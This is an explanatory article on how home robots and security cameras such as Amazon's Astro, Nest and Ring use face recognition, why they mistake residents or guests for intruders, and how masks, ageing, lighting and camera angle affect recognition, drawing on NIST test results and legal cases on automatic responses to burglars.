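# Home robots that mistake residents for intruders: recognition errors, the harm they can do, and how to reduce it

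## How home robots and cameras recognise the people they live with

Many home security cameras, and a few home robots, run face-recognition software that tries to tell residents from everyone else. A resident is anyone who lives in the home, whether or not they own the device. Some owners want the software for convenience, since an alert that names someone is more useful than one that only reports "a person". Others want it for security, in which case a failure to recognise someone can set off a warning or send a robot after them. The software may treat a resident it doesn't recognise exactly as it would treat an intruder, a person who is in the home without permission.

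In a hypothetical case, a nurse gets home at eleven at night, wearing a face mask and a cap pulled low. The hall is dark. A small wheeled robot with a camera turns into the hall while patrolling the ground floor. She has lived there for six years, and the robot has her face on file. In a fraction of a second, it runs a handful of computations that determine whether it greets her by name or warns her husband about a stranger.

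### From image to label

The software first checks only whether the picture contains a person. A detector can do this from the outline of a body, so the mask and cap hardly matter, and it very probably detects the nurse. This step sometimes fails. Google warns owners of its Nest cameras that the software may mistake a crawling person for a pet, or count someone and their reflection in a mirror as two people.

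Next, the software looks for a face in the picture. Amazon describes finding a face and recognising it as separate steps in "visual ID", a feature of its household robot Astro and its Echo Show screens. Both steps use convolutional neural networks, models that learn to pick out visual patterns by passing small filters across an image. If only a strip of the nurse's face shows between her cap and mask, the face detector may find no face, in which case the software never compares her with anyone.

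If the detector does find a face, a recognition model converts that part of the image into a list of numbers. Engineers train such models so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of two different people give dissimilar ones. The device already holds lists of this kind for the people it should recognise, and each stored list is a template. The software compares the new list with every template, gets a similarity score for each, and keeps the highest. Then it applies a match threshold, the score above which the system counts two images as the same person. If x is the new list, t_1 to t_n are the templates and T is the threshold, the rule is:

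best = the largest of s(x, t_1), ..., s(x, t_n)

label = the person whose template gave the best score, if best ≥ T; otherwise "unrecognised"

Different face-recognition systems score similarity on different scales. Grother, in slides on the face-recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the scores that four commercial systems gave to a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 system from Paravision gave 0.4118 and a 2024 system from Idemia gave 6803.72, and both were strong matches. A 2014 system from NEC gave 0.562, which was a failed match. A score has to be interpreted by how often photographs of two *different* people reach it. They reach the Paravision score less than once in two million comparisons, and the NEC score about twice in a thousand. A second 2014 system, from Cogent, gave the Lennon photographs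 a score that 48% of mismatched pairs would equal or beat, which makes it a typical score for two different people.

A maker who chooses a threshold is choosing what rate of wrong matches to accept. A higher threshold lets fewer strangers through but turns away more of the people on file. If the threshold keeps rising, wrong matches fall towards zero and failures to match the right person rise towards 100% (NIST, 2019).

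In the nurse's case, the mask hides much of what the model would measure. The numbers computed from her face differ too much from every template, including her own, for any score to reach the threshold, so the system labels her "unrecognised". It would probably have given her the same label if the face detector had found no face. Ring distinguishes between these situations. According to its *Familiar Faces* help page, an owner gets a "New Face" alert when the camera has had a clear view of a face that nobody has named, and a generic "Person" alert when distance, lighting or angle prevented identification. Ring adds that the generic alert may occasionally go out for people the owner has already named, which can include members of the household.

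Some systems use more than the face to recognise people. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* tells Nest owners that the system also uses body size, clothing colour and other signals when a face is not visible. These signals might help it recognise the nurse if she comes home in the coat she left in.

The device acts on a label only when a rule links that label to an action. It may show a greeting, save a clip or notify the owner, and Amazon documents that Astro may also follow an unrecognised person. This processing can run on the device or on a company's servers. Astro does its matching on board, whereas Ring told the digital-rights group EFF (2025) that its recognition runs in the cloud. The location matters a great deal for privacy but has little bearing on recognition errors, because a resident's match score can fall below the threshold in either place.

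### Enrolment

A home robot or camera can recognise a person only after enrolment, when the system stores images of them as a template for later matching. Makers handle enrolment in two different ways.

To enrol on Amazon's Astro, a resident faces the camera for a series of headshots from five required angles. The device checks the quality of each picture and prompts the resident to improve the lighting if the room is too dark. It then computes one list of numbers per angle. It also keeps the pictures, so that it can recompute the lists when Amazon updates the recognition model, without residents having to pose again. Up to ten members of a household can enrol, and they must do so separately on each device. The device deletes a person's visual ID if it has not recognised their face for 18 months. If Astro keeps failing to recognise someone, Amazon recommends deleting that person's profile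 and enrolling them again.

Ring and Nest cameras collect faces as people walk past, and the owner names them afterwards. When a Nest camera detects an unfamiliar face, the app prompts the owner to say whether it belongs to someone they know. Ring stores unnamed faces in a library with room for 50 profiles, deletes any new face that does not reappear within 30 days, and erases the whole library after 180 days without a recognition. Residents don't have to pose for photographs, but the quality of each template depends on the images the camera happened to capture and on whether the owner labelled them correctly. Ring tells owners to remove photographs of other people from a profile to keep recognition accurate. A stranger's picture saved under a resident's name could lead the system to identify that stranger as the resident.

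*Familiar Face Analytics*, a help page from the home-alarm company Alarm.com, recommends at least five images per person, taken by day, at twilight and at night in infrared. Daylight images alone are evidently not enough for a camera to recognise someone reliably in the grey infrared pictures it takes at night.

### Why "none of them" has to be a possible answer

The simplest form of recognition, called closed-set identification, works only if everyone who appears is already on file. The software matches each person to the closest stored template. This fails in a home, where visitors such as plumbers are not on file. The system would identify a burglar as the resident he most resembled and let him in.

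Homes need open-set identification, which means deciding whether someone is enrolled and, if so, who they are. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a paper on police use of face search, points out that most academic research has instead studied the closed-set problem, in which the person is always in the gallery (the set of people on file). The paper links this gap in the research to false arrests in which the top-ranked candidate was innocent and the person in the picture was not in the gallery.

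A household system compares a face with far fewer stored templates than a police search does, so it has fewer chances to make a wrong match. A full Astro stores five templates for each of ten people, or 50 in all. If a stranger's face matches any one template with probability f at a given threshold, the chance that it matches at least one of the 50 is no more than 50 × f. At the strict threshold for Grother's modern systems, which gives one wrong match in two million comparisons, that chance is at most 1 in 40,000. Police searching a million faces at the same threshold would get about one wrong match every two searches.

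The maker of a home device can therefore set a more lenient threshold than the police can, so that fewer residents are rejected. There is a limit, because a more lenient threshold also accepts more strangers. At two wrong matches per thousand comparisons, an Astro with the maximum number of people enrolled could already mistake up to one stranger in ten for an enrolled person. That figure is for random strangers, but Google lists close relatives among the people its cameras have trouble telling apart, so a resident's brother is more likely to be accepted than an unrelated burglar. Amazon's description of visual ID gives neither a threshold nor an error rate, so buyers cannot tell from it how Astro balances rejecting residents against accepting strangers.

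Open-set identification can classify someone as matching none of the residents, which allows the software to detect a burglar but also to mistake the nurse for an intruder. A closed-set system would have given her a resident's name, perhaps the wrong one, and no alarm would have followed.

### Two errors, and a trap in their names

An intruder alarm can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the system treats a resident or welcome visitor as an intruder. A missed intruder is one the system treats as someone who belongs in the home. Both failures usually come from errors in the matching step. A false alarm usually starts with a false rejection, in which the software fails to match an enrolled person to their own template. In a false acceptance, the software matches a stranger to an enrolled person's template.

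In the technical literature, "positive" means that the system found a match, whereas for an intruder alarm it means that the system found an intruder, so "false positive" and "false negative" swap meanings. NIST defines a false negative as a failure to associate two images of one person, and a false positive as a mistaken association of two different people. In a discussion of iris recognition, it explains that a false negative would keep an authorised user out and a false positive would let an unauthorised one in.

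| What happens | In a face-recognition report | For an intruder alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A masked resident fails to match her own template | False negative (false rejection) | False positive: a false alarm |
| A burglar matches a resident's template | False positive (false acceptance) | False negative: a missed intruder |
| A welcome guest, never enrolled, matches nobody | Correct result | False positive: a false alarm |

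In the table, the alarm treats every unmatched person as an intruder, though its rule could be written differently. Under this rule, the guest in the last row sets off a false alarm even though the face recognition worked perfectly, so better matching alone cannot eliminate false alarms.

When a maker advertises a very low false positive rate, as the face-recognition literature usually defines it, this means the device will rarely mistake a stranger for a family member. Buyers can't tell from this rate how often the device will mistake family members for strangers. If the maker achieved the low rate by raising the threshold for a match, those mistakes will be more common.

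### What is on sale in 2026

Among home devices, cameras are the easiest place for a buyer to find face recognition. Google offers it on Nest cameras with a Google Home Premium subscription. Jungco (2025) reported in *Amazon’s Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* that Ring, which Amazon owns, was starting its US rollout that December. Ring now offers the feature in the United States and Canada, except in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec, where it cites local legislation. The feature is off until the owner turns it on. Blink, another Amazon camera brand, is gradually releasing a beta version in the US, Canada and the UK, according to its *AI Feature* page. All these makers document that their cameras identify people by name. A fixed camera cannot pursue anyone, though, and a failed match usually results in a phone notification.

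The toy maker Anki, which shut down in 2019, had built a small robot that could recognise people's faces and follow their movements (Fortune, 2021). Most newer robots are further from use in homes. In March 2026 Amazon bought Fauna Robotics, whose humanoid robot Sprout can dance and pick up toys, according to Associated Press' *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). At the time of the purchase, Amazon had not yet decided how to market the technology to consumers, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Buys Fauna Robotics in Push Toward Consumer Humanoids*.

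Colin Angle, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has shown a furry four-legged companion robot called the Familiar. It has no price or release date, and according to Fox News, its maker says the unveiling was not a product launch. The maker also says the Familiar can read facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Mint, describes it as ambling from room to room and logging information about its owners. A robot can read expressions without identifying people, but one that builds up a memory of a household would presumably need to tell its members apart. Neither Fox News nor Calo mentions a way for the Familiar to do this.

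Amazon introduced Astro in 2021. The launch announcement, *Meet Astro, a home robot unlike any other*, promised alerts about unrecognised people and autonomous patrols while the owner was out. The robot has not sold widely. In March 2026, The American Bazaar reported that it cost $1,600 and was sold only by invitation.

It is less clear whether Astro still patrols homes. When Amazon ended the business version of Astro in 2024, GeekWire reported that the company would also discontinue Astro Secure, its paid patrol service, for home users. Yet Amazon's help page still offers patrols, and the "investigation" of unrecognised people, to owners with a Ring Home subscription. The message to business customers that GeekWire quoted calls the Ring plan Ring Protect, so Amazon may have revised the help page since then and kept home patrols under the newer plan. According to the documentation, Astro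 compares faces with those of enrolled residents, and owners can have it send an alert when it finds no match.

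## Why an unrecognised person is not yet an intruder

A device that follows people or locks doors against them because their faces scored too low has treated "unrecognised" as if it meant "intruder". Getting from a low similarity score to a hostile response takes a chain of five claims:

1. The software found no match for this person.
2. So this person is not enrolled.
3. So they have no permission to be here.
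4. So they are dangerous.
5. So acting against them is justified.

Designers seldom write these claims down, but a designer who gives a robot the rule "if unrecognised, follow" has assumed most of them. Any of the four inferences can be wrong even when the earlier ones are right. If each were right nine times in ten, all four would be right only about two times in three. Where burglars are rare, some of the inferences are right far less often than nine times in ten.

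### A face on a T-shirt

Software can fail to recognise a person because it compared the wrong face with the templates. In September 2018 B.J. May, a homeowner in Georgia, had paired a Nest Hello doorbell with an electronic lock and set the door to lock whenever the doorbell detected an unfamiliar face. According to KTVU's *Mistaken Identity*, when he came home in a Batman T-shirt, the software apparently picked out the cartoon face on the shirt instead of his own, found no match, and the door locked.

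The comparison correctly found no match, since nobody had enrolled Batman, but the system then wrongly applied that result to the man wearing the shirt. A more accurate matching model would not have helped him. The system needed evidence of whether the face belonged to the person at the door, such as whether it was at the top of a body or in the middle of one.

May got in by typing his PIN, and GeekWire adds that the Nest app on his phone would have worked too. He had set the system only to lock the door, so a wrong result delayed him by a few seconds. If it had also unlocked for familiar faces, a burglar could have tried holding up a photograph of him. May said he had not saved Batman as a familiar face, because a criminal might then wear the same shirt to get in.

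The story is based on May's own posts and screenshot, and Nest had not replied to KTVU when the station published it. But similar errors are common enough for Google to plan for them. Google warns that actors on a television can set off unfamiliar-face alerts, and its app has a category for paintings and other objects that the software has mistaken for people.

### Thirty seconds without an answer

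A failed match is good evidence that someone is not enrolled if the image was clear enough that an enrolled person would normally have matched, but hardly any evidence if the image was poor. The nurse, for example, is enrolled, but the robot doesn't recognise her in her mask and cap.

According to Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, its cameras alert the owner to an unfamiliar face when they detect one, but send a plain "person" alert when they cannot determine whether the face is familiar. The plain alert is a form of abstention, in which a system reports uncertainty instead of choosing a label.

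An early design for Amazon's Astro seems to have had no such outcome. In September 2021, on the day Amazon announced the robot, Vice's technology site Motherboard published extracts from leaked development documents, which call the robot Vesta and its security software Sentry. When the robot met someone it did not recognise, it was first to try to identify them. The rule for what came next was, in substance:

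follow the person if (Sentry identifies them as unknown) or (30 seconds pass without an identification)

The robot was to respond in the same way whether Sentry identified someone as unknown, rightly or wrongly, or 30 seconds passed without a conclusion. The flow chart called this response "stranger investigation" in both cases. Someone Sentry had not yet identified was therefore treated as a stranger after 30 seconds, even though the delay gave no information about who the person was. A resident who stood at the sink for that long with her back to the robot would have been investigated as a stranger.

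Waiting can add evidence if the robot spends the time collecting clear views, but repeated failures to match add less than they would if they were independent. Suppose one clear view of a resident fails to match one time in ten. If the failures were independent, ten in a row would happen once in ten billion tries, and a robot that saw ten could be nearly certain that the person was not enrolled. But the nurse's mask spoils every view in the same way, so ten failures are little better evidence than one.

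There is still a reasonable case for a time limit, because without one a burglar who kept his hood up would stay unidentified and the robot would never react. Following someone may also help the robot identify them, since Amazon describes an investigation by the finished product as moving to get a better look. *Amazon's new Astro robot is a 'privacy nightmare'* (Smith, 2021) quotes a further line of the leaked rule, which says the investigation was to end as soon as the robot recognised an enrolled person. A resident could therefore stop the pursuit by showing her face, if she knew to do so and her face then matched. Meanwhile, according to Motherboard, the robot would generally record her and upload the video. The designers could have kept the time limit but had the robot move for a better view, or ask a question, before it treated anyone as a stranger.

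Amazon disputed the reporting. According to The Verge's *Amazon Astro is ‘terrible’ and will ‘throw itself down’ stairs*, the company suggested that the documents were outdated. It also called the accounts of Astro's performance, mast and safety systems inaccurate, citing tens of thousands of hours of testing with beta participants. Its published statement did not address the rule for following people. Amazon evidently kept part of that rule, since the finished robot can still follow unrecognised people. Amazon's documentation does not mention a 30-second limit, so the company may have dropped the timer before the robot went on sale.

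Motherboard's anonymous sources, who had worked on Astro, also predicted that it would throw itself down stairs and called its person detection unreliable. Tuohy, in *Amazon Astro review*, tested the finished robot at home for four weeks. Contrary to the sources' prediction, it never fell down the stairs. But its alerts about unknown people were often about people it was supposed to know, and it often misidentified Tuohy's daughter as Tuohy. A test in one household, with no counts, cannot give an error rate, but it does show that in a real home the step from "no match" to "not enrolled" failed often enough to annoy the owner. The robot's terms of use, last dated August 2023, disclaim any guarantee that its alerts are accurate (Amazon, 2023).

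### Guests, carers and firefighters

Even when the software correctly finds that the person in the hall has no template, that person may have permission to be there. Permission means that someone entitled to give it has allowed this person into this place at this time. A resident usually gives it, often by opening the door, and templates do not record it.

An overnight guest may be invited but match no face the system knows. Manufacturers' labels tend not to distinguish such guests from intruders. Tapo cameras mark every unfamiliar face as a "stranger", according to TP-Link's *Local Facial Recognition* (2025). One owner replied to that post that none of the available categories fitted a yard worker who brings his family or an exterminator who comes every other month. The owner knew and liked these people and wanted a tag such as "contractor". The security brand eufy also files automatically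 captured faces under "Stranger Faces", though one of them may turn out to be a relative, a friend or a courier, according to eufy's *About Face Manager*.

The eufy hub can also notify the owner and carry out some automatic actions when a stranger appears several times. This could flag someone who is watching the house, but it will more reliably flag a home carer who comes every morning, because the carer appears far more often than a burglar would.

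Enrolling the carer stops that false alarm but creates a new problem, because her permission has limits. She may be welcome in the bedroom at nine on a Tuesday but not in the study at three in the morning, and her face gets the same recognition score in both places. Google suggests "mail carrier" as a possible name for a face profile. A resident who sees that name in an alert knows that the mail carrier is allowed on the doorstep but not on the landing, although the name alone doesn't set that limit for the camera.

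Sometimes the camera captures good evidence that a person has permission to enter, but the alert leaves it out. A guest who walks in beside a resident is very probably welcome. Google says that when a Nest camera detects a familiar and an unfamiliar face together, it sends an alert about the unfamiliar one. An owner whose husband held the door for a guest would have to open the video to see that he was there.

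A firefighter is a harder case, because perhaps nobody in the house invited them. They arrive in a helmet and breathing mask while the smoke alarm sounds, and they may have just broken a window to get in. Astro can investigate both an unrecognised person and the sound of breaking glass, so both would lead it to investigate the firefighter. Forced entry is about the strongest sign of an intruder that a household sensor can detect, but a firefighter who forces entry has every right to be inside.

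The discontinued business version of Astro left this judgement to people. Ring listed an unrecognised person, alongside smoke alarms and breaking glass, as an event that gave remote guards access to the robot's live video. A guard could then speak to the person through the robot or ask for emergency responders. This is better than an automatic response because a guard can ask people what they are doing there. But a guard who doesn't know the family would still have to call someone who does to tell a relative from a burglar posing as one.

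### A burglar who runs away

Even a real intruder may not be dangerous, in the sense of being likely to injure somebody unless stopped. For example, a man might climb in through a kitchen window without permission, intending to steal, then hear a dog and run away. He was an intruder, but once he has fled he threatens nobody in the house.

The leaked lines of Astro's rule contain no exception for a person who is leaving. This would matter little in practice, because Tuohy gives the robot's top speed as a little over two miles an hour. But a faster robot, or one that happened to block the only exit, could cause a confrontation with someone who was trying to leave.

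Courts have dealt with a cruder automatic response to burglars. In May 1970, after some tools had been stolen from his home in San Anselmo, California, Don Ceballos noticed pry marks on his garage door. He mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire if the door opened several inches. Two days later, while Ceballos was out, a 16-year-old boy forced the lock and pulled the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. Neither he nor the 15-year-old with him had a gun or a knife. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the conviction in *People v. Ceballos* (Burke, 1974).

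Ceballos justified presuming danger by testifying that he did not want to come home one night and find a thief inside. He said thieves are usually desperate and will pick up a weapon. The court instead considered the circumstances that afternoon, when only the two boys were on the premises, and reasoned that the burglary threatened nobody with death or serious injury. That reasoning also applies well to a patrol robot in Away mode, which owners use when they have gone out. If the house is empty, an intruder endangers property, and a hostile robot could hurt only the intruder or someone it has mistaken for one.

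Even real danger does not justify every response. A response is justified if whoever chooses it has good grounds to think that the threat is real and continuing, and that nothing milder would stop it. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, says in *Householders and the use of force against intruders* (2013) that a householder who has knocked an intruder unconscious and then decides to hurt them further may face prosecution. By then the intruder is no longer dangerous. Under the same guidance, chasing a burglar who runs away is no longer self-defence, so the same degree of force may not be reasonable, though a rugby tackle or a single blow probably would be.

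In both legal sources, it matters greatly that a person is there to judge the situation. The English guidance protects householders who do what they honestly and instinctively believe is necessary in the heat of the moment, but distinguishes this from setting a trap to hurt an expected intruder. A UK government page, *Using reasonable force against intruders*, likewise warns that people who plan a trap instead of calling the police can be prosecuted. Burke reasoned that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas a trap gun fires at whoever opens the door, including children, firemen and policemen. Ceballos argued that he could use a device to do anything he could lawfully have done in person. The court refused to adopt that rule in criminal cases because guilt would then depend on who happened to walk in.

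An owner who picks a robot's response from a settings menu is, like Ceballos, deciding how to treat someone they haven't yet seen. The comparison is limited because his case was about deadly force, and neither the court nor the prosecutors were writing about robots that can recognise faces or be called off. A phone alert needs very little justification and a recording somewhat more, so the permitted response should depend on how much of the chain the evidence supports.

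### A former partner with a template

An intruder can also be someone the robot recognises. Suppose a woman's former partner moved out in the spring after threatening her, and in the autumn he lets himself in with an old key. He enrolled on the household's Astro when he lived there, and his visual ID has not expired. The robot correctly recognises him, so it does not send the alert for unrecognised people.

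He is an intruder because she has withdrawn her permission, and he is the most dangerous person likely to enter that house. The robot misses him, but this isn't a false acceptance, because the software correctly matched him to his own template. Under the leaked rule, he could have ended an investigation by pulling down his hood so that Astro recognised him. Astro can also find an enrolled person on request, so he might be able to use it to look for her.

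She can delete his visual ID, but he then becomes an unrecognised person and sets off the same alert as a plumber would. That is better than no alert, but it doesn't tell her that it is him. It would be safer to keep his template and record separately that he must not be there. Some cameras come close to this. TP-Link lets owners choose particular familiar people and notifies them whenever the camera recognises one. A Nest alert includes the name saved with the face, so she would know at once that it was him.

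The same features can work against her. In a letter about Ring's face recognition, Amazon (2025) presents it partly as a way to reduce notifications about familiar people's routine comings and goings. If she muted his alerts while they lived together, she has to remember to turn them back on. Google gives every member of a home in its app, except young children, access to the library of faces, so she also needs to remove him from the app so that he can't rename or delete profiles.

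### What evidence each claim would need

A better camera or a more accurate model helps with the first two claims but does very little for the others, because a similarity score does not indicate whether a person was invited or what they intend to do.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where a home system could get it |
|---|---|---|
| No match for this person | The face in the comparison belongs to the person in view | A check that the face moves with a body and is not a picture or a screen |
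| Not enrolled | Views clear enough that an enrolled person would normally have matched | Several angles in good light, with the face uncovered |
| No permission | Whom the residents have admitted, to which rooms and at what hours | A resident's answer, a guest list, a carer's schedule, an entry code |
| Dangerous | A weapon, a threat or an attack, and someone present who could be hurt | A person watching live video, or a call from someone in the house |
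| Action justified | The threat continues, and no milder response would end it | A person who judges at that moment and can stop the device |

May's PIN belongs in the row on permission. It showed that he knew a code the household gives only to people it lets in, and that was enough to open the door regardless of how the camera had classified his shirt. It did not prove who he was, since anyone who knew the code could have typed it. A code can also keep working after permission ends, so when the former partner moves out, the household has to change the PIN as well as the locks.

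## How a changed appearance defeats recognition

False rejections, the usual first cause of false alarms, can come from a change in the person or a change in the image, according to NIST. A new beard changes the person, and a dark hall changes the image. In a home, a low score is only one of four things that can go wrong:

- The software finds no usable face, so it has nothing to compare.
- The software takes something else for a face, or takes the person for something else.
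- The software finds the right face, but the score falls below the match threshold.
- The software matches the resident to someone else.

A fix for one of these failures may not help with another. A more lenient threshold helps a resident whose score falls just short, but not one whose face the detector never found. When the robot mistakes a resident for someone else, it often raises no alarm, because the label still names a member of the household.

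### One resident, three scores

In this example, which uses invented scores, a camera has a match threshold of 0.60. On an ordinary evening, a resident's face scores 0.82 against his template. After he grows a beard, it scores 0.71. One night he comes home in a cap and a face mask and scores 0.52, so the camera reports an unrecognised person. The table adds a more lenient threshold and a stricter one.

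| Look | Invented score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | Match | Match | Match |
| New beard | 0.71 | Match | Match | No match |
| Cap and mask | 0.52 | Match | No match | No match |

The beard has halved his margin above the 0.60 threshold, from 0.22 to 0.11, though the alerts still name him. Suppose that dim light would lower his score by another 0.12. He would pass clean-shaven in dim light, at 0.70, and bearded in good light, at 0.71, but bearded in dim light he would score 0.59 and fail. With a real face, the effects may not add up so neatly. Still, an owner who has seen the camera recognize a bearded face for a month may be surprised when it fails one evening.

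At a threshold of 0.50, the robot would accept the masked resident, but it would also accept more strangers. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities, so his score of 0.52 does not mean a 52% chance that he is the resident.

Even at 0.52, his own template may have been the closest in the household, but it was not close enough to count as a match. Similarly, in NIST's 2019 searches of a gallery of 12 million people, there were at least 5% of images for which the right person often ranked first, but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

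### No face to compare

Software can detect a person but be unable to use their face for recognition. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), NIST's first study of face masks, measured how often each algorithm failed to produce a template from a picture of a masked face. Many algorithms rarely failed, but some had failure rates as high as 100%. An algorithm can fail because it detects no face or because it rejects a detected face without processing it.

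The camera also can't see a resident's face when she walks away from it or stands at the sink with her back to it. In *Toward Building Safer Smart Homes for the People with Disabilities*, Alam, Mahmud and Yeasin (2020) built a prototype that tells a disabled resident who is at the door. They found that face recognition failed when the camera had no front view, so they added a separate person detector that runs first and lets the prototype at least report that someone is about to come in.

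Google advises owners to mount cameras six to eight feet above the ground, in a place where people walk towards the lens and come within ten feet of it. In an older version of this advice, Google explained that a camera near head level can see a face under a hat. A small robot's camera sits below that height, and if the robot drives up behind someone, it can't see their face.

### Pets, mirrors and television

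Google publishes a list of things that its cameras and doorbells confuse. Its older list is longer than the current one.

| In front of the camera | What the camera may report | On Google's current list? |
|---|---|---|
| A person crawling on the ground | A pet | Yes |
| A person bent over to do housework | An animal | No, older list only |
| A person beside a mirror | Two people | Yes |
| Someone on a television screen | A person inside the home | Yes |
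| A T-shirt with a picture of a dog | An animal | Yes |
| A close relative of an enrolled person | The wrong member of the family | Yes |

In the older list, Google also warned that its software might misidentify objects such as a shadow or a bush, and that cameras might have trouble recognising someone whose hat or mask obstructs the face. Google has since dropped the warnings about hats, masks and housework. The software may have improved, or Google may only have shortened the help page.

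These confusions carry different risks for a resident. A person the camera mistakes for a pet will probably not set off an intruder alarm, though an intruder on his hands and knees might not either. Mistaking a face on television for a real one is riskier, because it could set off an alert while a resident is alone on the sofa, and a robot that came to investigate would find her there.

The face-recognition step can make the same kind of mistake, as happened when a doorbell compared the cartoon on a man's T-shirt instead of his face. Ngan and colleagues point out that an algorithm may produce a template, the list of numbers used for comparison, from something that is not a face. The comparison still runs and gives a low score, so nothing looks wrong. They suspected patterned masks might cause more of these errors but tested only plain ones.

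### Masks, hats and glasses

Face masks are the best-measured change of appearance, because airports had to deal with masked travellers during the pandemic. In their July 2020 study, Ngan and colleagues compared a good, unmasked photograph of each traveller, from an application for immigration benefits, with a webcam picture from a border crossing, to which they had added a mask using software. They ran 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million images of a million people.

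When set to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked travellers. With the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face, they failed on about 5%. Some other algorithms that failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) added 65 newer algorithms to the test in November 2020. Some developers had cut their failure rates on masked faces up to tenfold. The best algorithms now failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about the same rate as the best algorithms on unmasked faces in mid-2017. Several that did well on unmasked faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

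By December 2023 the best results were much better. The lowest failure rate for masked faces in NIST's continuing test was 0.60%, according to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by Neurotechnology, whose own algorithm came third in the test.

| Date of results | Algorithms | Best without mask | Best with mask | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 89 | 0.3% | About 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
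| November 2020 | 152 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 263 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 2023 figures are more impressive than they look, because the threshold was ten times stricter. A mask still more than quadrupled the lowest failure rate, but the best algorithm would have failed to match a masked person at a border camera only about six times in a thousand.

Her robot at home may do much worse. One reason is that its algorithm may handle masks poorly, and nobody outside the maker knows which algorithm it runs. In slides on pre-pandemic software, NIST (2020) compared two algorithms that performed almost equally well on bare faces. With a mask, the failure rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4% for one and from 1% to 43% for the other. A buyer who tried both at home without a mask would probably notice no difference.

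Recognition failures also depend on the mask's position, shape and color. For the median newer algorithm in the November study, a mask pulled below the nose multiplied failures by about 6, a mask in the usual position by about 20, and one that reached almost to the eyes by about 30. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many failures as rounder, N95-type masks. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, but the researchers could not explain why.

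A second attempt at recognition may not help if the algorithm itself handles masks badly. A border officer can ask a traveller to pull the mask down, but a resident at home may not know that the robot has failed to recognise her.

The nurse's cap makes recognition even harder, since it covers the forehead that a mask leaves bare. The NIST mask studies did not test the effect of hats, glasses or eye protection, although some of the travellers wore glasses.

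Good software can recognize a person in sunglasses. Grother used a 2008 photograph of himself in sunglasses to search a gallery of 12 million people with 15 algorithms from around 2023. His 2004 portrait ranked first with a high score. The test used one person's holiday pictures, so it cannot give a failure rate.

### Beards, make-up and injuries

A beard hides the jaw and changes the texture of the lower face, but leaves the nose and usually the mouth in view. Make-up changes the colour of lips, brows and skin, and shading can make a cheek look a different shape. Hair loss mostly affects the top of the head, much of which is outside the area a face model uses.

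There are fewer measurements of everyday changes such as beards, make-up and baldness than of masks. In slides from June 2026, Grother lists the errors that remain after years of improvement as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. The everyday changes are not on the list, which is some evidence that they seldom defeat a leading algorithm on their own, at least with good photographs. We can infer little from it about a resident in a dim hall whose score was already close to the threshold.

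Injury has been on NIST's list since at least 2019, although neither list gives a rate for it. Swelling changes a face's proportions, surgery can change them permanently, and a dressing hides part of the face as a mask does. A camera that collects new pictures every week can keep up with a growing beard, but an injury is sudden, and a resident who comes home from jaw surgery looks different from every picture on file.

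### Children outgrow their templates

Ageing slowly reduces a person's similarity to an old photograph. The effect is usually small from year to year in adults, but teenagers change faster, and Grother's slides include figures for them.

In that test NIST used photographs of people arriving by air. The gallery held 1.6 million entries, balanced by sex and age group, and NIST ran 3.8 million searches with pictures taken 10 to 15 years after enrolment. In searches after ten years, an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males first photographed in their early teens. Recognition worked best for people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other algorithms did much better, so the software is partly responsible for the errors.

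These rates do not apply to home robots. Amazon introduced Astro only in 2021, so none has held a face template for ten years, and a robot that compares faces with only a few enrolled people can use a more lenient matching threshold. But a child enrolled at four will change more by seven than most adults do in three years, and the youngest group in these results were already teenagers. How soon a home robot stops recognising a small child remains unclear.

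A face template can also become outdated without anyone noticing. Astro's 18-month limit on unused visual IDs does not prevent this, because a child whom the robot recognises every day never reaches it. As her face changes, her match score could fall a little each month but stay high enough for the robot to recognise her. Wet hair and a scarf could then lower the score enough for recognition to fail.

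### A dark hall and a camera near the floor

Grother describes face recognition as reliable inside a "capture envelope", a range of conditions that includes lighting, sharpness, expression and head angle. According to the slides, the head should tilt sideways by no more than 8 degrees, turn left or right by no more than 5, and nod up or down by no more than 5.

A low robot can hardly meet the last of these limits. Suppose its camera is 40 cm above the floor and a resident's face is at 1.6 m. If she looks straight ahead from two metres away, the camera sees her face from 31 degrees below. To reduce the angle to 5 degrees, the robot would have to stand almost 14 metres away. She could remove most of the angle by looking down at the robot, but people do not always look at a machine they pass in the hall.

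A face is harder to recognise from far away because it covers fewer pixels. For example, if a camera has a 100-degree field of view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, a resident whose eyes are about 6.3 cm apart would have about 25 pixels between her eyes at two metres and only four at 14 metres. The robot's own movement can put it where her face appears tiny or at a bad angle.

Leading algorithms can recognize faces at extreme head angles. In Grother's 2026 demonstration with ten algorithms, the 2004 portrait was the top match for a photograph with the head pitched by 55 degrees and for another in full profile. Those results again concern one person, and they may not hold for the cheaper software that a home device might run. False matches and missed matches both increase as the head turns, according to the same slides.

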